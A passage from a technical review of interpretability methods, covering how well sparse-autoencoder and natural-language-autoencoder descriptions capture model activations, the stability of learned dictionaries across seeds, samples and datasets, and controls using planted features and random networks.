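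When every latent had a predicted value, the model did about as well as a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero gave a similar result, so using the 32,768 descriptions was about as effective as using none. Without the adjustment, the model did almost as badly as an untrained one. The same experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results. In their later work on intruder tests, Paulo and Belrose describe the attempt as having "mostly negative results".

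The main problem was false alarms. Only about one latent in a thousand is active at a time. A judge that recognised every active latent and wrongly accepted just 1% of the inactive ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.995 in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples. In the model, the same judge would switch on the 32 correct latents and about 327 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the latents it switched on would be wrong. The actual false-alarm rate was about 20%, or more than 6,000 wrong latents per token. The adjustment removed many of these, but it also switched off latents that should have been active.

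A description can therefore score well in detection and still be too vague to replace the latent. However, the experiment doesn't show that the latents have no clear meaning, because Llama 3 8B is a weak judge by current standards and may have caused some of the false alarms. When the true distribution of activations guided the adjustment more exactly, the rewritten model did better than the zeroed one.

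A newer approach, the natural language autoencoder, trains the descriptions themselves instead of using a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how one language model turns an activation into English text and another turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The text replaces the concept scores, and the second model is a learned surrogate with far more capacity than ConceptSHAP's.

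*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which a natural language autoencoder started out producing implausible claims. By the end of training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. The encoder and decoder can evidently learn a shared code in which a sentence identifies an activation without being true of it.

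A reader that took no part in the training can't use such a code. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B, the model under study, guess a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from the descriptions of four to eight activations. Its guesses were more accurate from the descriptions than from the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. At least for these attributes, the English descriptions carry information that a reader can use without the trained decoder.

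## Stability across seeds, samples and datasets

The scores described so far all belong to one finished dictionary, and repeating the search may produce a different one. Researchers can change three things between one search and the next:

- The random seed is the number that determines an algorithm's random choices, such as the starting weights of an autoencoder. The data stay the same, so any difference comes from the search itself.
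- The sample is the set of inputs drawn from one source. Searching another thousand photographs of rabbits shows whether the concepts depend on which photographs someone happened to pick.
- The dataset is the source itself. Some differences between datasets are legitimate, because no algorithm can find a concept of stripes in pictures without stripes.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of the concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary, so concept 5 of one run may reappear as concept 812 of the next. Researchers therefore compute the cosine between every concept vector of the first run and every one of the second, pair up the vectors and summarise the cosines of the pairs. With m concepts in each run, the two usual summaries are

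nearest-neighbour average = (1/m) Σ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, v′ⱼ)

one-to-one average = (1/m) max_π Σ cos(vᵢ, v′_π(i))

Both sums are over the concepts i from the first run. In the second formula, π assigns each concept a different partner, and the maximum is over all such assignments.

Suppose the first run finds concepts A, B and C, the second finds X, Y and Z, and the cosines are as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
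|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The nearest neighbour of both A and B is X, so the nearest-neighbour average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. In a one-to-one matching, only one of them can be paired with X. The best assignment pairs A with X, B with Z and C with Y, which gives (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63. The nearest-neighbour average is never lower than the one-to-one average, because it matches each concept to the most similar one in the other run, even if another concept has the same match. It also depends on the direction of comparison. From the second run to the first, it is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.63, because Z has a similarity of only 0.3 to its nearest neighbour.

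One-to-one matching can also mislead, because if A and B are near-duplicates, B gets a poor partner even though the second run did find the concept. One-to-one matching is better for measuring whether two dictionaries are the same, while nearest neighbours are better for checking whether a particular concept has reappeared. With three concepts, there are only six assignments to try. For larger dictionaries, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without trying them all.

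Some researchers report the share of concepts with a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.7, instead of an average. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so this is a lenient standard for calling them the same concept. Low averages also need a baseline. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 latents on the 128-number activations of small networks that solve physics equations. The one-to-one average cosine between seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1–2% of latents exceeded 0.7. A random direction in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.27 with the nearest of 512 other random directions, so these dictionaries were not much more alike than random ones.

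### Another sample of the same images

In their 2023 comparison of discovery methods, Fel and colleagues repeated each search on different subsets of 1,000 images and matched the results one to one. They did this for ten ImageNet classes at the penultimate layer of three classifiers. The scores are distances between matched results, so lower is better.

| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
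|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

PCA's poor result may come from directions with nearly equal variance. If the activations vary almost equally along two directions, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would do almost as well, so a new sample can rotate both concept vectors within that plane.

Part of the contrast may also come from using cosines to measure similarity. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that cosines exaggerate similarity when all the vectors share a large common component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but once we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. ResNet50's activations at this layer are never negative, so the vectors from k-means and NMF aren't either, and any two of them have a cosine of at least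 zero. PCA's vectors are at right angles to one another, so their cosines aren't inflated in this way.

Sparse autoencoders are also sensitive to the sample. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues report that altering 5% or 10% of the dataset affected stability about as much as changing the seed did.

### Another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents. Besides its concept vector, each latent has an encoder vector, which the autoencoder uses to compute the concept score. They matched latents between the two autoencoders twice, once by concept vector and once by encoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with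 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching.

By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, the share was 30%. The cosines fell into two groups, one from close matches and one from latents with no real counterpart. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching left the share essentially unchanged.

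Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of each dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. If the trend holds, combining a handful of runs won't produce a complete list of latents.

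Dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents when they were larger or had more latents active at a time, while longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose also found that, at similar sparsity, TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries did. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU type has a penalty on the sum of the scores, called an L1 penalty.

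In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. TopK was more consistent than the standard type in the settings they chose. Paulo and Belrose suggest that dead latents, which never activate, may explain part of the disagreement. A dead latent receives little or no training, so its vector stays near its random starting point and has no counterpart in another run. The type with more dead latents in a given experiment will therefore look less stable.

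Song and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model. This isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because an average of 0.80 is possible with anywhere from a third to all of the latents above 0.7. If a third matched perfectly and the rest had cosines just below 0.7, the average would still be about 0.80. Their measure also ignores signs, so it counts two opposite vectors as the same concept. The two results also come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they don't contradict each other as sharply as they appear to.

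### Latents that return and latents that don't

An average over a dictionary doesn't tell users whether the concept they are looking at would survive another run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. All 96 received the same billion tokens in the same order. For latent i of one autoencoder, they computed

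pᵢ = (1/95) Σ 1(maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, v′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7)

which is the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contain a close match. They call a latent stable if pᵢ is at least 0.95, so that at least 91 of the other runs contain it, and unstable if pᵢ is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average pᵢ was about 0.75.

A user can check one concept with three new runs instead of 95. A latent with pᵢ = 0.95 reappears in all three runs 86% of the time, while one with pᵢ = 0.05 does so about one time in 8,000.

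To find out which latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones from the reconstruction. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing the unstable latents eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations. This still had little effect on the explained variance or on GPT-2's next-token prediction, while removing the stable latents did much more damage. The stable latents therefore carry most of the dictionary's predictive signal, though some of them also activate more strongly, which the activation count ignores. The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

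Training for longer reduced the unstable share only up to a point. It levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

The unstable latents were not simply noise. They evidently occupy much the same region in each run, even though the individual vectors differ. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions each group of concept vectors spread over, and got 59–65% of the available dimensions for the unstable group and about 80% for the stable one. The main directions of one run's unstable vectors also approximated the unstable vectors in other runs well. This is partly expected, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains on average 60% of a random vector's squared length. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable vectors in one run did about as well on the vectors of another.

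Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activation equally well from different vectors. Suppose the part of an activation that lies in a certain plane is (3, 1). A dictionary with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it with scores of 3 and 1, and a dictionary with (1, 1) and (1, −1) rebuilds it just as well with scores of 2 and 1. Both pairs span the plane, but each vector is 45 degrees from its closest match in the other pair. The mismatch can be larger in more dimensions. In a 16-dimensional subspace, there can be two complete sets of mutually perpendicular vectors in which no vector from one set has a cosine above 0.25 with any vector from the other.

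Sparsity normally helps choose between such dictionaries. If many activations lay exactly along (1, 0), the first dictionary would need one latent to represent each of them, and the second would need two. But if the activations rarely line up with any particular direction in the plane, sparsity gives little reason to prefer one pair over the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional activations. They made 100 true directions, of which 80 could point anywhere in the space and 20 lay in a single plane, and formed each activation by adding eight of them. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly from every seed. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs and matched the true directions poorly. But as a group, these latents spread over fewer dimensions than the other latents,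 and the subspaces they spanned in different runs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

The learned vectors can't have recovered the plane perfectly. They must have bunched together or pointed partly out of it, because twenty vectors spread evenly over a plane would each lie within 9 degrees of a vector in any other such set, and all of them would count as found again. The experiment shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

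### Training for stability

The same study compared several types of autoencoder on GPT-2. The table shows those with about 60 active latents. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
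| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Better reconstruction goes with lower stability here, but the trade-off varies. With more active latents, JumpReLU and TopK both explained 90.2% of the variance, but JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs, removed duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder, though the method requires training several autoencoders first.

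Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the training of a single autoencoder instead. In standard training, a latent's encoder vector w and its concept vector v can point in unrelated directions. Aligned training forces their inner product to be 1, so that if an activation is exactly s times v and there are no constant terms, the encoder gives it the score s. The method trains a free vector a and computes

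w = a + [(1 − a · v) / ‖v‖²] v

For v = (2, 0, 1) and a = (1, 1, 0), the inner product a · v is 2 and ‖v‖² is 5. This gives w = (1, 1, 0) − 0.2 × (2, 0, 1) = (0.6, 1, −0.2), and w · v = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, aligned TopK dictionaries from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than standard ones were. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since aligned training nearly eliminated them, while about 20% of the latents in small standard ReLU autoencoders were dead. The comparison also used nearest neighbours, which would not reveal duplicates. Brzozowski and Chung tested two models and leave open whether the benefit holds for larger ones.

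Archetypal autoencoders restrict the concept vectors themselves. Fel and colleagues require each one to be close to a weighted average of real activations. With the concept vectors as the rows of D,

D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are k-means cluster centres of the activations, 32,000 in the main experiments. Each row of W holds nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size. On the vision model DINOv2, this design raised the one-to-one average between runs from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

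In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung attribute this gain to how the dictionary is initialised. The published method starts with W as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so the concept vectors begin as the cluster centres. Because every run uses the same centres, the dictionaries are identical before training begins. The seeds still change the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but the runs don't have to converge on the same concepts from different starting dictionaries.

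To separate the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same cluster centres. They used DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits and activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. The table shows the one-to-one distance between two runs, where lower means more alike, followed by the share of variance explained.

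| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 / 0.573 | 0.200 / 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 / 0.542 | 0.170 / 0.758 |
| TopK, cluster centres as start | 0.068 / 0.570 | 0.112 / 0.914 |

The shared start alone made the runs more alike than the archetypal method did, and it reduced reconstruction quality less. In a longer experiment on Pythia, both types began from random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance to the nearest neighbour had fallen to about 0.17 for TopK, but only from 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal version. The restriction seems to have made the runs converge more slowly.

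These tests cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, so the restriction might help elsewhere. They are still strong evidence that the 0.93 doesn't measure what it appears to measure. Because the cluster centres come from the data, starting every run from them would be a legitimate way to get reproducible dictionaries if k-means found nearly the same centres with a new seed or sample. Testing this would require recomputing the centres for every run, but even the experiment with random starts kept them fixed.

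Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the published Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had used these autoencoders to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think that their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Another dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the dataset but kept the same network and explanation method. They used labelled concepts, not discovered ones. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, both have labels for objects and their parts.

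Their simplest method predicts the network's output from the labels of the objects in an image. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. For a cornfield, "dog" was one of the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The researchers also labeled individual neurons by the objects that activate them, using ADE20k and then Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The score for the other dataset's label was usually too low to suggest that a neuron responded to both objects.

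For TCAV, a vector was learned for each of 32 concepts from each of two datasets. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, although both usually distinguished images with the concept from images without it quite well. Both can do so because a vector only has to separate the two groups of images it was trained on, and many directions can do that. The low cosine shows that a vector learned from one dataset may not be safe to use on another, but not that the network represents concepts such as "ceiling" or "rock" in two ways.

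Discovery methods don't depend on labels, so they aren't affected by which objects a dataset's annotators chose to mark. But they still depend on which patterns are common in the images and which images are available as top examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data that resemble the network's training data. Some evidence suggests that this also matters for autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which training on text generated by the language model itself made dictionaries more stable across seeds.

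### One set of concepts or many

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. The training objective has many local optima, and different seeds lead to different ones. They also found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries, though one would expect more if these were converging on a single correct set.

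Song and colleagues think that better methods can achieve consistency, based on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct a set of activations exactly, using at most k nonzero scores for each activation, and neither dictionary can produce the same activation from two different sets of k scores. Then the two contain the same concept vectors, apart from order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK autoencoder pushes it towards these conditions. In a test with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, the TopK vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder.

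Real dictionaries are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They leave reconstruction errors, and the theorem's set of activations has k × C(d, k)² members, where d is the number of latents and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 activations for the small test, and a number with more than 360 digits for an autoencoder like those trained on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and 64 active. Smaller sets may well be enough, as they were in the test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

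The theorem also helps explain the unstable latents. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with 20 vectors in one plane can produce the same activation from different sets of scores. This violates the theorem's second condition, and Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders learned different latents in this case. The subspace spanned by such a group of latents may be a better unit of explanation than any single vector in it.

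Both sides can therefore be right about different latents. Half of the latents in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, which would be hard to explain if every decomposition were equally good. But the unstable share levelled off with more training, when it should have kept falling if better training would reveal a single correct set. A different objective might still reveal one, as the results for ReLU autoencoders show that changing the objective can almost eliminate unstable latents.

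Agreement between runs can also come from the method instead of the network. PCA generally returns the same directions on the same data because the researcher requires them to be at right angles. Some properties may be stable even when the vectors are not. Patil and colleagues removed latents from their physics networks and report that the share of the output affected was similar across seeds, even though the dictionaries had little in common. They changed the network's seed, however, rather than the autoencoder's. They give a spread of less than 0.05 for four of six equations, but their table, which seems to include differences between concepts, shows spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

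The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to report stability across seeds along with reconstruction error, and to present an autoencoder's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. That description fits the unstable tenth of GPT-2's latents better than the half that nearly every run found. But that half has proved stable only for one type of autoencoder at one size, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues in which the latents changed with dictionary size.

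## Controls with known concepts and with random networks

Tests of concepts can be wrong too, and researchers check them in two ways. They can apply a test where they know the right answer and see whether that answer scores high, or apply it where there should be nothing to find and see whether the score is low. Kumar and Ahuja checked surrogates this way with their perfect and randomised explanations. Checks of coherence and of discovery methods mostly use artificial data and random weights.

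### Five shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues made pictures from 15 shapes, including a cross. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing in a picture, in a random colour and position, and different shapes never overlapped. Every picture had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was "yes" if shape 3 was present, and another was "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. They then used several discovery methods to find five concepts each in a network that predicts the labels. A good method should return the first five shapes.

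Twenty graduate students judged the results. For each concept, they saw the ten image patches nearest to its vector and chose which one of the 15 shapes the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges. The table shows the average number of distinct relevant shapes the students found and how many of their five answers matched the most common answer for that method.

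| Method | Relevant shapes found | Answers in agreement | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |

Random guessing would find 5 × (1 − (14/15)⁵) ≈ 1.5 relevant shapes on average. All eight students who judged ACE with patches found exactly three, so the other two were probably missed because of the method and not because of student error. The students also agreed on almost all their answers, so a study that measured only agreement would have scored ACE nearly as high as the new method.

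The alignment score needs no human judges. It is the average, over the five relevant shapes, of how accurately the best concept vector for each shape separates pictures with the shape from pictures without it. Each shape is in half the pictures, so guessing gives about 0.5.

Of the other methods, only PCA failed on coherence, with one concept that showed two shapes in all ten patches. ACE failed by returning the same shape more than once, and k-means by returning one concept unrelated to the relevant shapes.

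The new method's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because Yeh and colleagues designed both the method and the data. Their method searches for concepts that help to predict the labels, and the correct concepts in the data are the shapes that determine the labels. PCA and k-means do not use the labels. ACE chose its concepts by TCAV score, which can miss concepts that matter only in combination, and five of the 15 labels use XOR. The new method also favours concepts found in compact parts of a picture, which suits small separate shapes better than textures or scenes. Every method was set to find five concepts, but the right number is not known for a real network.

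The new method's alignment stayed above 0.93 over a wide range of settings, so it didn't depend on tuning them precisely. The study shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. However, the answer key describes the data rather than the network, which could in principle represent "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3" as a single feature. A method that found this feature would have scored lower even though it described the network correctly.

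### Planting thousands of features

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders usually generate activations directly instead of taking them from a network, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their 3,200 known directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried an easier version in which all directions were equally common. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

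Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial data more like what researchers expect in language models. Their benchmark has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active at a time. Most features belong to one of 128 family trees. Within a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is, and two siblings are never active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are very common while most are rare.

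They recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features in a language model. Two of their measures compare the result with the truth. One is the one-to-one average cosine from the comparison of seeds, with the true features as the second dictionary and signs ignored. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes

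F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and the recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the latent. A latent that never misses its feature but is wrong half the time it activates has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so F1 = 0.67.

Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation without the rest, scored best on both measures but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations well, but partly by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. Because the data satisfy the assumption behind sparse autoencoders by design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test, and a type that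 fails it is unlikely to work on a real language model.

Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of autoencoder on the same benchmark, each at two levels of sparsity, and got a different ranking. Matryoshka did worst, and explained variance put the eight autoencoders in almost the same order as recovery did (the Spearman correlation of their published figures is 0.98). They used different settings and measured recovery by nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching. The level of explained variance was still misleading, since one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.32. Whether explained variance ranks dictionaries correctly seems to depend on which dictionaries are compared and how recovery is defined.

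### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin used these planted features to test three of its scores. He trained 35 autoencoders of five types and checked whether those that recovered the features better also scored higher.

- Sparse probing picks the k latents most useful for detecting a concept and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from them.
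- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than of others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being male and being a doctor. It then removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

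The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the one-to-one average cosine with the true features. Chanin assumed that a dictionary of 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The last column is a negative control that uses rarer features, which the dictionaries should not have learned, so its correlations should be near zero.

| Score | Common features | Rare features |
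|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | – |

With 35 autoencoders, a correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance. The correlation for sparse probing is above this range, the one for TPP at N = 10 is within it, and SCR at N = 500 ranks the better dictionaries lower. SCR at N = 10 has a correlation of 0.65, but when Chanin tested a perfect dictionary, made from the true features and their exact activations, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he changed the artificial data in reasonable ways, SCR's correlation with recovery varied from 0.90 to −0.10.

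Sparse probing can identify a bad dictionary but has trouble telling good ones apart. With k = 16, nearly every autoencoder detected the common features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the autoencoders' average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Planted features can't test the scores that language models give to descriptions, because the features are random directions and there is no text for a model to read and describe. Researchers have used random networks as the control for those scores instead.

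### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
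- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control, in which the weights are the trained ones but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs

The autoencoders were fully trained in every case. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

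In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found in 2023 that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. The overlap therefore seems to depend on model size.

For example, an autoencoder found a latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model whose three strongest examples all contained the token "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". The latent's description was much vaguer and mentioned parts of proper nouns, surnames and foreign words. The test correctly counts this latent as coherent, but the untrained network had not learned a concept of festivals.

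A random network can produce such a latent because it gives "Fest" the same starting vector every time. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Σ zⱼdⱼ. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ zⱼ(Wdⱼ)

which is a sparse sum with the same scores zⱼ and new directions Wdⱼ. The layer doesn't need to have learned anything to pass the pattern on. Real layers are not just matrices, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with a nonlinear step also seemed to preserve this structure, and sometimes to make the activations sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

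The control supports the idea that the pattern comes from the input. Random weights with normal text gave high scores, while trained weights without consistent token vectors gave scores near chance. (A trained network also can't process random vectors as it normally processes text, so the control removes more than the identity of the tokens.) A high coherence score is therefore evidence of a regularity in the activations, but that regularity may already have been in the text.

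Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. Their explanation is that individual words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input.

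### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made part of the dictionary random. In one baseline, they fixed the concept vectors at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active. In a third, called soft-frozen, they trained the concept vectors but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

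The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. It gives probing accuracy for a single latent and for five latents.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, 1 / 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 / 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 / 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed concept vectors | 0.570 | 0.692 / 0.797 | 0.554 |
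| Fixed encoder vectors | 0.475 | 0.638 / 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether swapping latents changes one fact and leaves others unchanged. If the latents for "Paris" take their values from "Tokyo", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The score averages how well the swap changes the first fact and how well it preserves the others.

No single baseline in the table matches fully trained autoencoders on every score, so the paper's report that its baselines match them is true only if one picks the best baseline for each score. In probing with one latent, the fixed concept vectors keep about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, and the soft-frozen ones keep 72%. In one-sided tests across two models and three layers, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons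 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

Some of those comparisons were unlikely to reveal a difference. On the other two layers, every editing score was between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the fact it was meant to change but preserves all the others. One autoencoder on Llama-3-8B had collapsed completely. It explained no variance, and probing it did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

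The soft-frozen result on layer 12 is harder to dismiss, but these concept vectors are less random than they sound. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so v can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a particular feature, but they mean reaching it exactly. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31. With that limit, single-latent probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

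For coherence, the fixed encoder is the most relevant baseline, because judges only see which texts activate a latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions for 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder and scored them by detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, whose encoder was free to learn. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So the score distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones, at least on average. But 30% of a dictionary with 73,728 latents is more than 20,000, so anyone looking for attractive examples will find plenty even in a largely random dictionary.

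Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of sparse autoencoder also train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several seeds and report the gap for each score separately.

### Looking for what training adds

One reply to the untrained-network result is to measure how abstract the features are as well as how coherent. Heap and colleagues tried a simple version. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

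H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more general ideas. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise this way.

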